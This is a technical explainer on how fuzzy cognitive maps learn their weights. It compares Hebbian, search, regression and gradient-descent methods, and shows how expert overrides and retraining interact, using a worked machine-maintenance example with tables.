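In the hotel map, a person chose the concepts and an algorithm fitted the weights. Such algorithms fall into four main families. Hebbian rules adjust an expert's weights when concepts vary together. Search methods try many complete sets of weights, regression solves for the weights directly, and gradient descent improves them in small steps. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* describes regression and gradient descent as a new generation of methods. Search methods are more than twenty years old, but researchers still publish new versions.

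### Hebbian rules

The psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of learning is often summed up as "neurons that fire together, wire together". Dickerson and Kosko turned this idea into the first learning rule for fuzzy cognitive maps, differential Hebbian learning. It starts from an expert's matrix and compares how two concepts change. The usual formula is

new w_ij = w_ij + c × (Δ_i × Δ_j - w_ij)

where Δ_i and Δ_j are the changes in concepts i and j, and c is a small learning rate. The modeller applies it whenever concept i has changed.

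Suppose the engineers record only the direction of each change, as +1 or -1, and both wear and maintenance rise in the same week. With c = 0.1, the two arrows between them change as follows:

| Arrow | Expert's weight | Calculation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear to maintenance | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 - 0.5) | 0.55 |
| Maintenance to wear | -0.7 | -0.7 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.7) | -0.53 |

The first update is sensible, but the second is a mistake. Maintenance rose because wear did, and the product of the two changes is the same whichever concept is the cause. After six such weeks in a row, the arrow from maintenance to wear would turn positive. Comparing each change in the cause with the change in the effect one step later would help.

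The size of the learned weight is also hard to interpret. If the engineers record actual changes, say 0.3 for wear and 0.4 for maintenance, the product is only 0.12. The weight from wear to maintenance then falls from 0.5 to 0.462, even though both rose together, as a positive weight implies. Over time the weight approaches the average product of the changes, not the strength that the update rule needs.

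Tsimenidis (2021), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, describes several later versions. Nonlinear Hebbian learning uses the concepts' levels instead of their changes, and a simple form of it is

new w_ij = w_ij + η × A_j × (A_i - w_ij × A_j)

with η as the learning rate. It keeps the expert's arrows and adjusts only their weights, until the map settles or comes close enough to a state the expert wants. Active Hebbian learning suits systems whose concepts change in a known order. It adjusts every weight, including the zeros, so it can add arrows that no expert drew.

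Neither version needs a historical record, which makes them attractive where data are scarce, but without one nothing constrains the weights to match the real system. In the machine map, wear is the only cause of failure risk. One nonlinear update at the fixed point, with η = 0.1, raises the weight of that link from 0.8 to 0.806. Further updates would keep raising it towards 1, however strong the real effect is, so its final value depends on when the modeller stops. Tsimenidis reports that a data-driven variant, which uses historical records, gives better results when there are enough of them.

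### Search methods

Search methods start from a record of how the system behaved. They look for the weights that make the map's runs match it, which usually means minimising the average squared error:

J = (1 / mnk) × the sum of (recorded value - simulated value)²

*The Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps With Noisy Data* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives this form for m starting states, n concepts and k steps, with every weight limited to the range from -1 to 1.

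A genetic algorithm begins with a population of random weight matrices. It runs each one from the recorded starting states, scores it by J, and keeps the better ones. It then mixes their weights, makes small random changes, and repeats the process. Particle swarm optimisation repeatedly shifts each candidate matrix's weights towards the best values that candidate has had so far and the best that any candidate in the swarm has had. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best weights, but both need only a score, so they work with any activation function and any goal that a modeller can compute.

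Their main weakness is the amount of computation they need. A map of N concepts has N(N - 1) possible arrows, each with a weight, so 4 concepts allow 12 weights, 20 allow 380, and 300 allow 89,700. Researchers have built specialised genetic algorithms for maps of up to 500 concepts, but it is hard to choose between algorithms. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* criticises the field's lack of standard tests, while new general-purpose search methods keep appearing (57 in 2020 and 2021 alone).

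Searching for weights also doesn't ensure that the arrows keep their meaning. Tsimenidis warns that particle swarm optimisation needs constraints, because without them it can change a map so much that it no longer represents the system.

### Regression

Feng and colleagues avoid the search by inverting the activation function. If wear at the next step is f(sum), applying the inverse of f to the recorded wear gives the sum, which is linear in the unknown weights. Each recorded step therefore gives one linear equation, and the modeller can solve for the weights on the links into each concept separately. With m runs of k steps, there are mk equations for n unknown weights.

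In the machine map this is especially easy, because clipped linear activation leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged. The run in the first section gives these equations for the three possible arrows into wear:

| Step | Workload | Maintenance | Failure risk | Wear at next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.312 | 0.4635 |

Steps 1 and 3 repeat the equations of steps 0 and 2.

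Real measurements contain noise, so usually no set of weights satisfies every equation. The Moore-Penrose inverse, which generalises the ordinary matrix inverse, then gives the weights with the smallest squared error. These weights are X⁺Y, where X holds the recorded causes, Y holds the reversed values of the effect, and X⁺ is the Moore-Penrose inverse of X. The calculation takes one pass and always returns the same answer. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* describes a hybrid in which an expert sets the arrows among the input concepts, the map runs for a fixed number of steps, and a single regression supplies the arrows to the outputs.

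Reversing a sigmoid can magnify noise. With the standard settings, a reading of 0.99 instead of 0.98 changes the reversed value by 0.70, but 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes it by only 0.04. Small errors near the ends of the scale can therefore dominate the fit, and a reading of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite inverse. The method also fits one step at a time from recorded values, so small errors can build up when the map runs on its own output.

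### Gradient descent

Gradient descent calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces it:

new w = w - η × (change in error per unit change in w)

A fuzzy cognitive map uses the same weights at every step, so they can be learned with backpropagation through time. This algorithm treats a run of ten steps, for example, as a neural network with ten layers that share one weight matrix, and it traces the final error back through all of them. It needs a smooth activation function and examples of the correct output.

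Suppose the factory's records put failure risk at 0.4, while the map settles at 0.356. The next table shows how strongly the settled failure risk responds to each existing arrow, and the weights after one step with η = 0.83:

| Arrow | Weight before | Change in failure risk per unit of weight | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload to wear | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.644 |
| Wear to failure risk | 0.800 | 0.444 | 0.833 |
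| Wear to maintenance | 0.500 | -0.184 | 0.486 |
| Maintenance to wear | -0.700 | 0.132 | -0.690 |

Failure risk now settles at 0.401, so the fit is almost perfect. But if the gap comes from a less effective maintenance crew, the right correction is the engineer's earlier change of the weight from -0.7 to -0.4, which also gives 0.4. Gradient descent instead makes its largest change to the arrow that most affects the output, whether or not that arrow was wrong. If it could also add missing arrows, it would make its largest change to a new arrow directly from workload to failure risk, which would count the same effect twice.

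In practice, the error signal fades as the algorithm traces it back. The slope of a standard sigmoid is at most 0.25, so the signal shrinks at least fourfold with each step along a chain of arrows. *Backpropagation through time learning for recurrence-aware long-term cognitive networks* (Napoles, Jastrzebska and colleagues, 2024) adds a mechanism to counter this problem in one successor of the classic map. On 20 problems with several numerical outputs, the method had lower prediction errors than other leading learning methods.

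*Attractor FCM* (Kafantaris, 2026) avoids unrolling for the main weight update. It finds the map's fixed point with Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations, then adjusts the weights to move that point towards a target. In a test with 20 concepts, its error was 0.0125, compared with 0.0398 for ordinary gradient descent and about 1.30 for both a Hebbian rule and a search method. The targets came from invented scenarios, so a low error shows that the algorithm can steer a map to a chosen state but does not show that its weights describe anything real. In an ecological scenario, the method's error varied from 1.040 in the main comparison to 0.026 in a later one.

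### Choosing a method

For a small map drawn by experts, the choice of learning method depends mainly on whether there are records of the system over time. Without records, a Hebbian rule can adjust the weights so that the map settles where the experts expect, but they should check every weight it changes. With records of even a few varied runs, a search or a regression limited to the experts' arrows is more likely to describe the system accurately. A search is practical for a map this small and can handle goals that regression cannot.

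Classification and forecasting usually involve more concepts and far more data, which favours regression and gradient descent. Hebbian rules do badly on these tasks. According to *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*, the researchers who pioneered map-based classifiers in 2008 later advised against Hebbian learning because it gets stuck at weights that small changes cannot improve. In *A Review Study of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps in Engineering*, Karatzinis and Boutalis (2025) surveyed 80 studies across 15 areas of engineering and listed sensitivity to shifts in the data among the main limitations. Weights learned under one set of operating conditions may therefore need refitting under another.

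Many forecasting methods also change what the concepts are. They split a single series, such as electricity demand, into several artificial series that capture its fast and slow movements, and make each one a concept. An engineer can judge from experience whether maintenance reduces wear, but has little basis for checking a weight between the second and fourth components of demand.

### Different maps can fit the same data

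A learning algorithm chooses weights only to make an error small. Even when the fit is perfect, those weights can differ from the ones an expert would choose to describe cause and effect.

The machine's own equations show how. Failure risk is always exactly 1.6 times maintenance in that run, because both follow wear by one step. The data therefore fix only a combination of two weights:

(maintenance to wear) + 1.6 × (failure risk to wear) = -0.7

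Any pair of weights that satisfies this equation reproduces the whole run. The table shows three, along with what each map gives if the plant holds maintenance at 0.5:

| Map | Maintenance to wear | Failure risk to wear | Failure risk with maintenance at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | -0.700 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Moore-Penrose solution | -0.197 | -0.315 | 0.321 |
| Failure risk only | 0 | -0.4375 | 0.356 |

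In the last map, extra maintenance has no effect. The Moore-Penrose inverse produces the second map because, among solutions that fit equally well, it returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and splitting an effect between two arrows makes that sum smaller. This adds a false arrow and weakens the real one by more than two thirds.

More readings of the same kind would not determine the weights. Once the machine reaches its fixed point, every further step repeats the same equation, so a year of steady operation adds only one distinct equation. The modeller needs runs from different starting states, such as one that starts just after a major service, when maintenance is high and failure risk is low. Alternatively, an expert can rule out the arrow from failure risk to wear, which leaves -0.7 as the only solution.

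Noise makes the problem worse, because chance patterns in the data give almost every possible arrow a small nonzero weight. Learned maps therefore tend to have far more arrows than maps drawn by people. A 20-concept map could have 380 weights for a reader to interpret, many of which would change if the modeller collected the data again.

The scale of the weights can be arbitrary too. A sigmoid multiplies the incoming sum by its steepness λ, so a weight of 0.6 with λ = 5 has the same effect as a weight of 3 with λ = 1. Two learned maps with different steepness therefore can't be compared weight by weight. The same problem affects "nonsynaptic" learning, which keeps the expert's weights fixed but changes their effects by training the activation functions.

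Privacy protection can distort weights further. Hospitals can avoid sharing patient records by each training a map and sharing only its weights, often with random noise added so that nobody can identify individual patients. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* warns that this noise can erase weak but genuine arrows and create false ones.

### Penalties for dense maps

The usual remedy is to penalize each arrow. Density is the number of nonzero weights divided by N², so the machine map's density is 4/16 = 0.25. Some search methods treat low error and low density as separate goals, and others combine them into one score. We have good reason to expect few arrows in large systems. For example, Feng and colleagues mention a simulated gene network with 300 nodes but only 439 of the 89,700 possible arrows.

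Their own method minimises, for each concept,

fitting error + β × (sum of the absolute weights) - α × (entropy of the weights)

where β and α set the importance of the two extra terms. The middle term pushes weak weights to zero. The entropy term favours weights that are spread evenly over their range. Feng and colleagues regard such a spread as more reasonable and report that the method is fast and copes well with noise. But a real system may have three strong influences and no weak ones, and then an even spread would misrepresent it.

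Penalties make a map easier to read, but they do not always leave the right arrows. For the machine, the absolute weights sum to 0.7 in the original map and 0.4375 in the map with the arrow from failure risk, so a penalty on this sum removes the real arrow and keeps the false one. The false arrow can have a smaller weight with the same effect because failure risk has larger values than maintenance. Penalizing the number of arrows would not favor the original map either, since each map has one arrow in question.

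Poczęta and colleagues use a score that also rewards strong weights:

error × (a₁ + a₂ × density + a₃ × (1 - share of weights stronger than 0.5))

Because the formula multiplies the error by everything else, all maps that fit perfectly score zero, and the penalty does not distinguish between them. With noisy data the scores do differ, but a weight of 0.51 may score better than one of 0.49 merely because 0.51 counts as strong. Another rule of thumb treats a concept that influences nothing as redundant. This rule would delete failure risk from the machine map, although it is the concept the plant manager cares about most.

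### Long-term cognitive networks

Some successors of the classic map remove the limits on weights to predict better. The best known are long-term cognitive networks, which keep one concept for each named variable but allow weights outside the range -1 to 1. A recurrence-aware version for classification has two parts. The first is a map of the input variables that runs for T steps under the quasi-nonlinear rule. The second connects every state of that run, including the starting state, to the possible classes. With 10 variables, 5 steps and 3 classes, the second part alone has 10 × 6 × 3 = 180 weights, and each variable affects each class through six of them.

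In the original version, the weights in both parts come from regression. For the map of inputs, the regression predicts each variable from all the others in the same record, with no time order, so the arrows measure association. Suppose a table of machines lists only wear and failure risk, and failure risk is always 0.8 times wear. The regression gives a weight of 0.8 to the arrow from wear to failure risk and 1.25 to the arrow from failure risk to wear. The second weight is useful for filling in a missing wear reading, but it is false as a causal claim and larger than any weight a classic map allows.

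For long time series, a related model divides the record into chunks and passes what it learned from one chunk to the next. In a study of wind turbines, it trained faster than other recurrent networks and was more accurate at default settings. Other researchers have put deep neural networks inside the map. One such model needed a separate procedure to estimate how strongly its concepts were connected, because the extra layers meant its weights could no longer be interpreted.

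### What classic maps cannot learn

The classic map cannot fit every relationship, which helps justify allowing larger weights and extra layers. Kreinovich and Stylios (2015) pointed out in *Why Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Are Efficient* that the single neuron behind each concept's update cannot reproduce even the product of two inputs. The weights fix the ratio between the inputs' effects in a neuron, whereas in a product each input's effect depends on the level of the other.

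Kreinovich and Stylios argued that this rarely matters for expert knowledge. People distinguish only about five to nine levels of a quantity, so the roughest expert estimates are accurate to about 20%. They compared the combined output of two independent neurons with the output of whichever neuron contributes more, and found that the typical size differs by only 15%. But two outputs can have similar typical sizes and still differ widely in individual cases. Under the same assumptions, the typical error from dropping the neuron that contributes less is half the typical size of the full output, well above 20%. The argument also covers only a single step, while a map runs for many.

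Repeated steps add a restriction of their own. Concepción and colleagues showed how to calculate the range that each concept can reach without knowing where the run starts. For the lowest possible value, they set every cause with a positive weight to its minimum and every cause with a negative weight to its maximum, and for the highest they do the reverse. With a standard sigmoid and workload held at 1, the machine's ranges shrink quickly:

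| Step | Wear | Maintenance | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.475 to 0.646 | 0.500 to 0.622 | 0.500 to 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.541 to 0.562 | 0.559 to 0.580 | 0.594 to 0.626 |
| 3 | 0.548 to 0.552 | 0.567 to 0.570 | 0.607 to 0.611 |

As the workload varies from 0 to 1, failure risk settles between 0.580 and 0.608. Learning can move this range by changing the weights, but the weights limit how far. With three possible causes and weights between -1 and 1, the weighted sum of a concept's inputs lies between -3 and 3, so the sigmoid stays between 0.047 and 0.953.

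*Classic Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Are Not Universal Approximators*, published in November 2025, builds its proof on results of this kind. The proof covers every activation function that is bounded and always increasing, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Tests on artificially generated maps also found large regions of possible values that the maps never produced. This limit comes from the model itself, so a better learning algorithm can't remove it.

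The same paper introduces two enhanced classifiers that replace the classic update rule with the quasi-nonlinear one, so each concept's starting value keeps contributing to the result. They also add a decision layer that uses the calculated ranges. For example, a failure risk of 0.605 is almost nine tenths of the way up the range from 0.580 to 0.608, though it would look moderate on a scale from 0 to 1. A form of backpropagation trains the classifiers for both accuracy and convergence, and they significantly outperformed the classic model on real datasets.

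A closely related student project suggests how large the gain might be. Quesada, Concepción and Vanhoof (2024), in *Backpropagation in Fuzzy Cognitive Map Model applied on classification problems*, combined the quasi-nonlinear rule, relative activation values and backpropagation. Their classifier averaged 82% accuracy on 34 public datasets, compared with 75% for an earlier map trained by particle swarm optimisation. They trained ten maps for each dataset and counted only the one that did best on the test data, so 82% is an optimistic estimate of accuracy on new cases.

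## How can experts override or constrain learned weights?

The machine's records cannot show whether maintenance or failure risk acts on wear, but an engineer can settle the matter by ruling out one of the two arrows. This is one of several ways to combine expert and learned weights. The table ranks them by how much authority the expert keeps, starting with the least:

| Method | What the algorithm can change | What the expert can count on |
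|---|---|---|
| Expert weights as a starting point | Every weight | Nothing in the final map |
| Limits on weights | Weights, within the limits | Signs, ranges and missing arrows |
| Some weights frozen | The other weights, usually those into the outputs | The frozen weights |
| All weights fixed, activation functions tuned | How strongly each concept responds | Every number on an arrow |
| Editing after training | Nothing, until the next training | The whole map, until the next training |

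The ranking concerns experts' control over the weights. Controlling a weight doesn't guarantee control over the map's predictions, because a change elsewhere in the map can cancel the effect of an unchanged weight.

### Expert weights as a starting point

Hebbian rules start from the expert's weight matrix and adjust weights in it. In *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Learning Using Particle Swarm Optimization*, Papageorgiou, Parsopoulos and colleagues (2005) regard this dependence on the initial matrix as the rules' main drawback, because a poor initial estimate can lead the map to an undesired state.

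With other algorithms, the expert's matrix may have little or no influence. A regression returns the same weights whatever the expert believed. When several sets of weights fit equally well, the result of gradient descent depends partly on its starting point. Suppose an engineer underestimates the effect of maintenance on wear and starts it at -0.4, with no arrow from failure risk to wear. Trained on the machine's run from the first section, gradient descent ends with -0.484 for maintenance and a new arrow of -0.135 from failure risk. The fit is perfect, but the true values are -0.7 and 0. The engineer knew that failure risk doesn't act on wear, but the zero was only a starting value that the algorithm could change.

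### Limits on sign, range and missing arrows

If the engineer forbids the arrow from failure risk to wear, the same algorithm reaches -0.7. A less certain expert can limit a weight to one sign (0 to 1 or -1 to 0) or to a narrower range.

Forbidding arrows also makes learning easier. *Information flow-based fuzzy cognitive maps with enhanced interpretability* (Tyrovolas, Liang and Stylios, 2023) models an industrial machine with a map of seven concepts, which allow 42 arrows. Fixing 33 of these at zero before training left nine weights and one setting of the update rule to learn. The zeros came from an automatic causal analysis, but an expert's list would work the same way.

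Nápoles, Vanhoenshoven and Vanhoof (2018) argue in *Short-term Cognitive Networks, Flexible Reasoning and Nonsynaptic Learning* that learned weights can be read as causes only if experts have set constraints beforehand. Constraints alone are not enough, since a weight can have the right sign and still be far too large.

Limits on the weights can also make the modeller's goal unreachable, as Papageorgiou and colleagues found with a map of a chemical tank. Two valves let liquids into the tank, where they react, and a third valve empties it. The map's five concepts are the three valves, the amount of liquid and the product's specific gravity, a measure of density. Experts gave a range for each of the eight weights. They also wanted the amount of liquid to settle between 0.68 and 0.70 and the specific gravity between 0.78 and 0.85.

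In 100 runs, particle swarm optimisation found no matrix that met all these demands. The best one gave 0.672 for the liquid and 0.731 for the specific gravity. The experts had disagreed widely about three of the weights, so the researchers dropped those ranges and kept only the signs. Dropping one or two of them did not help. Dropping all three did, but the freed weights ended up far from the experts' estimates:

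| Arrow | Experts' range | Average learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid to specific gravity | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.899 |
| Specific gravity to valve 1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.966 |
| Specific gravity to valve 3 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.104 |

Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that the experts' ranges were unsuitable. But the map's own formula may be to blame. Liquid is the only other concept that acts on specific gravity, and the update rule adds each concept's previous value to the sum. At a fixed point, therefore,

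specific gravity = sigmoid(specific gravity + w × liquid)

where w is the weight from liquid to specific gravity. With the steepness of 1 that the researchers used, w must be at least 0.69 for specific gravity to reach 0.78 while the liquid stays at or below 0.70. No weight between 0.2 and 0.4 could have met the target, however well the experts understood the tank. With a steepness of 1.5, the experts' original matrix settles at 0.69 for the liquid and 0.82 for specific gravity, which is inside both target ranges. The learned weight of 0.899 may simply make up for a poorly chosen steepness.

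The three weights on which the experts had agreed all finished at the edge of their ranges. Papageorgiou and colleagues take the narrow spread of these results as a sign that the ranges could be even tighter. It could equally mean that the algorithm would have moved the weights further without those limits.

### Frozen expert weights

In *Deterministic learning of hybrid Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and network reduction approaches*, Nápoles, Jastrzebska and colleagues (2020) proposed a hybrid design in which experts set the weights between inputs and a single regression determines the weights into the outputs. According to *Advanced Learning Algorithm to Create FCM Models From Quantitative Data*, a 2024 chapter on a model of this kind, the learning procedure never changes the experts' weights.

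The learned weights can still contradict the frozen ones. Suppose workload, wear and maintenance are the inputs, the engineer's three arrows among them are frozen, and failure risk is the output. The plant supplies settled values from runs at several workloads. In these records wear is always 0.444 times workload and maintenance is always 0.222 times workload, so the data cannot separate their effects. The Moore-Penrose inverse spreads the effect over all three:

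failure risk = 0.285 × workload + 0.127 × wear + 0.063 × maintenance

This formula fits every record exactly, but it has maintenance directly raising failure risk, even though the frozen part of the map correctly has maintenance reducing wear. If the plant holds maintenance at 0.5 at full workload, the hybrid map predicts that failure risk will fall only from 0.356 to 0.349, while the original map predicts a fall to 0.200.

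The engineer can prevent this by allowing only wear to act on failure risk, and the regression then returns the correct weight of 0.8. Nápoles and colleagues also propose a way to estimate each weight's relevance and two ways to recalibrate the map after removing unnecessary weights. Size alone would be a poor guide to relevance here, because the largest of the three weights belongs to workload, which doesn't act directly on failure risk.

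### Fixed weights and tuned activation functions

In their 2018 paper, Nápoles and colleagues leave the whole weight matrix to the expert and train only the activation functions. Each concept gets a flexible version of the sigmoid:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + q × e^(-λ(x - h)))^(1/v)

Gradient descent fits the four parameters separately for each concept and step. λ and h work as in the ordinary sigmoid, q also shifts the curve sideways, and v makes it asymmetric. The researchers were thinking of experts who know how variables are correlated but would not claim that one causes another. They therefore allow weights of any size and interpret each one like a regression coefficient, as the average change in one variable per unit change in another when the rest stay the same.

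All these functions rise with their input, so training preserves the expert's signs. It also preserves the ratios between the weights into any one concept, but it may change how strongly those weights act. Suppose training again has to raise the settled failure risk from 0.356 to 0.4. Multiplying the sum that reaches failure risk by 1.125 achieves this. The arrow from wear is still labelled 0.8 but now acts like one of 0.9. If the function were almost flat, a concept's causes would have almost no effect on it. Anyone who checks such a map therefore needs to see the functions as well as the weights.

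A later version also lets experts limit the activation values, so that training preserves what those values mean. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* reports that tuning has limited power to improve a map's convergence if the weights must stay fixed.

### Adding a fault that the data do not contain

An expert can override any weight by editing the finished map. Tyrovolas and colleagues argue that this lets a map represent something that has not yet happened, such as a new type of fault in a factory. A learning algorithm cannot find a fault that is absent from its data, but an engineer may know about it from the machine's design or a supplier's warning.

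Suppose the factory installs a new motor that can overheat under a heavy workload even when nothing is worn. The engineer adds an arrow of 0.3 from workload to failure risk. Because this overheating doesn't depend on wear, the arrow doesn't double-count the effect workload already has through wear. At full workload, failure risk rises from 0.356 to 0.656. If the factory holds maintenance at 0.5, failure risk is now 0.5 instead of 0.2, since servicing worn parts doesn't keep the motor from overheating.

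People can also edit other interpretable models, such as by changing a coefficient in a linear regression or adding a branch to a decision tree, so Tyrovolas and colleagues overstate the case when they say those models cannot offer this flexibility. The advantage of a fuzzy cognitive map is that the effects of an edit spread through its loops. In the first section's example, wear, maintenance and failure risk all moved to new levels when the engineer weakened the effect of maintenance on wear.

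A single weight can't represent every fault. Tyrovolas and colleagues tested their map on simulated data from a machine that fails if its power falls below 3,500 watts or rises above 9,000. An arrow from power to failure can have only one sign, so it can represent one of these dangers but not both. Even where an arrow can represent the fault, its size is still the engineer's estimate, and the old data cannot confirm that 0.3 is better than 0.1.

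### How retraining can cancel an edit

Some months later, the plant retrains the map on its old records, which contain settled values from before the new motor arrived. The algorithm has to keep the engineer's 0.3 but may change the weight w from wear to failure risk. In the old records, failure risk is 0.356 times workload and wear is 0.444 times workload, so the best fit satisfies

0.3 × workload + w × 0.444 × workload = 0.356 × workload

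Workload cancels out, and w falls from 0.8 to 0.125. The old predictions return at every workload:

| Map | Workload to failure risk | Wear to failure risk | Failure risk at full workload | Failure risk at half workload | Failure risk at full workload, maintenance held at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 | 0.8 | 0.356 | 0.178 | 0.200 |
| After the edit | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
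| After retraining | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.356 | 0.178 | 0.331 |

The engineer's arrow is still on the diagram, but the warning about the motor is gone. The last column shows that the map is now worse than if nobody had edited it. It greatly understates the benefit of maintenance for the old machine and understates the danger for the new one.

The plant could not detect the conflict from the training error, because the retrained map fits the old records perfectly. Records from the start of a run would have revealed it. Wear is still 0 then, so the edited map predicts a failure risk of 0.3 at the next step for any value of w, while the old records show 0.

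To prevent this, the engineer has to freeze every arrow into failure risk, not just the new one, which was already frozen. Even that may not be enough if the plant keeps no records of wear, because the algorithm could then offset the new arrow by lowering the map's value for wear. Frozen weights also cannot improve when better data arrive.

A better remedy is to mark the date the motor was replaced. When the algorithm fits records from before that date, it leaves out the new arrow, since the danger did not exist yet. The old records then support the weight of 0.8, and later ones can test the 0.3. If failure risk at full workload turns out to be 0.45, for instance, the engineer should reduce the new arrow's weight to about 0.09.

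The plant should also check the map after each retraining, when an edit is most likely to disappear. Measuring the error on past data is not enough. The engineer can rerun the case that prompted the edit and see whether failure risk at full workload is still near 0.656. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* warns that maps drift away from reality if modellers fail to validate and update them as new knowledge arrives.

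A written record of edits makes this check possible. It should give the old and new weights, the reason, the date, the person responsible and the prediction the edit was meant to change. Without this record, a new engineer who finds the weights 0.3 and 0.125 side by side cannot tell that the second cancels the first.

### Learning from target ranges without data

Experts sometimes know how a system should behave but have no records of it. Nápoles, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Map models without training data*, developed a method for control problems of this kind, such as keeping the liquid in a tank between two levels. The expert gives a target range for each concept and can also limit any weight. For each candidate matrix, a program calculates the limits of the range that every concept can reach, using an extended form of Concepción and colleagues' method.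 An optimiser then looks for the matrix that minimises

½ × the sum of (target limit - calculated limit)²

Papageorgiou and colleagues had also used target ranges instead of records, but they scored a weight matrix by the state the map settled into, whereas calculated limits cover all starting states at once.

The formula penalises a range that is too narrow as well as one that is too wide. For example, a map that always settles at 0.4 scores badly against a target of 0.2 to 0.6, even though it stays within that range. This suits the researchers, who want a map whose results depend on where it starts. They use the quasi-nonlinear rule, with a share of 20% for each concept's starting value.

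Their first test used a published map of two tanks with three valves and a heating element. They used the map's calculated limits as targets and gave each optimiser only the map's arrows and their signs. The best optimiser matched the limits with an average error of about 0.00002. In 1,000 runs from random starting states, every concept stayed within its calculated limits.

The researchers then generated 100 random maps with 5 to 15 concepts each and compared five optimisers. The table shows the average error and running time for three of them. L-BFGS-B and COBYLA use local approximations of the error, while differential evolution repeatedly improves a population of candidates.

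| Activation function | L-BFGS-B | COBYLA | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped linear, 0 to 1 | 0.0027 (9.0 s) | 0.000006 (18.9 s) | 0.0010 (549 s) |
| Clipped linear, -1 to 1 | 0.0008 (5.8 s) | 0.0058 (15.2 s) | 0.000000003 (579 s) |
| Sigmoid | 0.0073 (7.6 s) | 0.000005 (58.7 s) | 0.0090 (579 s) |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.0071 (4.5 s) | 0.36 (1.0 s) | 0.0039 (608 s) |

Nápoles and colleagues recommend COBYLA for values between 0 and 1 and L-BFGS-B for values between -1 and 1. COBYLA fails badly with the hyperbolic tangent, which outputs values between -1 and 1.

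All the targets in these tests came from existing maps, so a solution was certain to exist. Real experts may ask for ranges that conflict or that no permitted weights can produce. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest first calculating the widest range each concept could have under any weights between -1 and 1, so experts can avoid impossible targets.

Matching the targets also says little about whether the weights are right. A map with 15 concepts has only 30 target limits, but at the highest density in the tests it has about 170 weights, so very different maps could match equally well. And the guarantee that values stay in range applies to the map, not to the plant. Suppose the plant manager wants a failure risk of 0.3 at full workload. Two changes to the machine map would achieve it:

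| Change | Old weight | New weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear to maintenance | 0.5 | 0.857 | The crew responds more strongly to wear |
| Wear to failure risk | 0.8 | 0.675 | Wear is less dangerous than the engineers thought |

The manager can order the first change, but the second makes the machine look safer without altering it. An expert who uses this method should therefore fix the weights of the arrows that describe how the machine works and let the method adjust only those that represent decisions.

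### Learning one map from several

An algorithm can also learn how to combine maps drawn by several experts. Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, in *How to Combine Models?*, warn that the default method of combining maps may pass on one participant's errors. Nápoles, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based aggregation of quasi-nonlinear fuzzy cognitive maps*, note that existing methods make the combined map's weights resemble those of the individual maps but ignore its results, which often differ widely from the individual maps' results. Their method looks for a weight matrix that stays close to the experts' matrices and gives similar results from the same starting states. They report that it significantly outperformed leading alternatives on artificial maps and in a case study.

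The two goals can conflict. Averaging the weights of the two engineers who disagreed about dust gave a failure risk of 0.480, but the average of their two results is 0.547. To produce 0.547, the combined map needs a weight of 0.245 from maintenance to wear. A method that balances both goals would give a weight between 0 and 0.245, which would still hide the engineers' disagreement.

Combining maps also dilutes an override made by only one expert. When Adigun and colleagues gave their seven synthetic experts equal initial trust, the first expert's relevance weight ranged from 0.101 to 0.175 across four queries. With those weights, an arrow of 0.3 that only this expert had drawn would have a value of 0.030 to 0.053 in the combined map, depending on the query. If the group accepts the override, somebody should make it in the combined map.

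### Do overrides make a map more accurate?

The evidence that experts' corrections improve a map's predictions is thin, because none of these studies measured the effect on new cases. Papageorgiou and colleagues showed that their map could reach its targets once they had dropped some of the experts' limits, but they did not compare its predictions with measurements from a real tank. The experiments on learning without data tested how well optimisers match a given set of limits, with no experts involved. Tyrovolas and colleagues present editing as an advantage of fuzzy cognitive maps, but they designed their experiments to compare prediction and explanation.

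Overrides can probably help, since ruling out one arrow was enough to recover the machine's true weight. But an engineer who wrongly ruled out the arrow from maintenance to wear would also get a perfect fit, so we can't tell a good override from a bad one by how well the model fits existing data.

Researchers could easily test this directly with the simulated data that Tyrovolas and colleagues used, which contain 10,000 records and label each failure by type. They could remove all the failures caused by poor heat dissipation, train a map on the rest, and have engineers edit the map using a description of the missing fault. They could then use the removed records to measure how many of these failures the edited map catches and how many false alarms the edit adds. They could also retrain a third map with perhaps ten of the removed failures included. If it did as well as the edited map, the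 expert's edit would be useful only until about ten such failures had been recorded.

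## How is a what-if question put to a map, and when does the answer mean anything?

Once the engineers have agreed on the weights, a plant manager can ask what would happen if the machine went from half to full workload. The modeller first finds the baseline by clamping workload at 0.5 and running the map until its values settle, then changes workload to 1, runs the map again and compares the two end states. Policy researchers use the same procedure to compare programmes, as in *Evaluating poverty alleviation strategies in a developing country*.

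| Situation | Wear | Maintenance | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half workload (baseline) | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.178 |
| Full workload | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.356 |
| Full workload, maintenance clamped at 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Full workload, extra maintenance crew | 0.300 | 0.428 | 0.240 |

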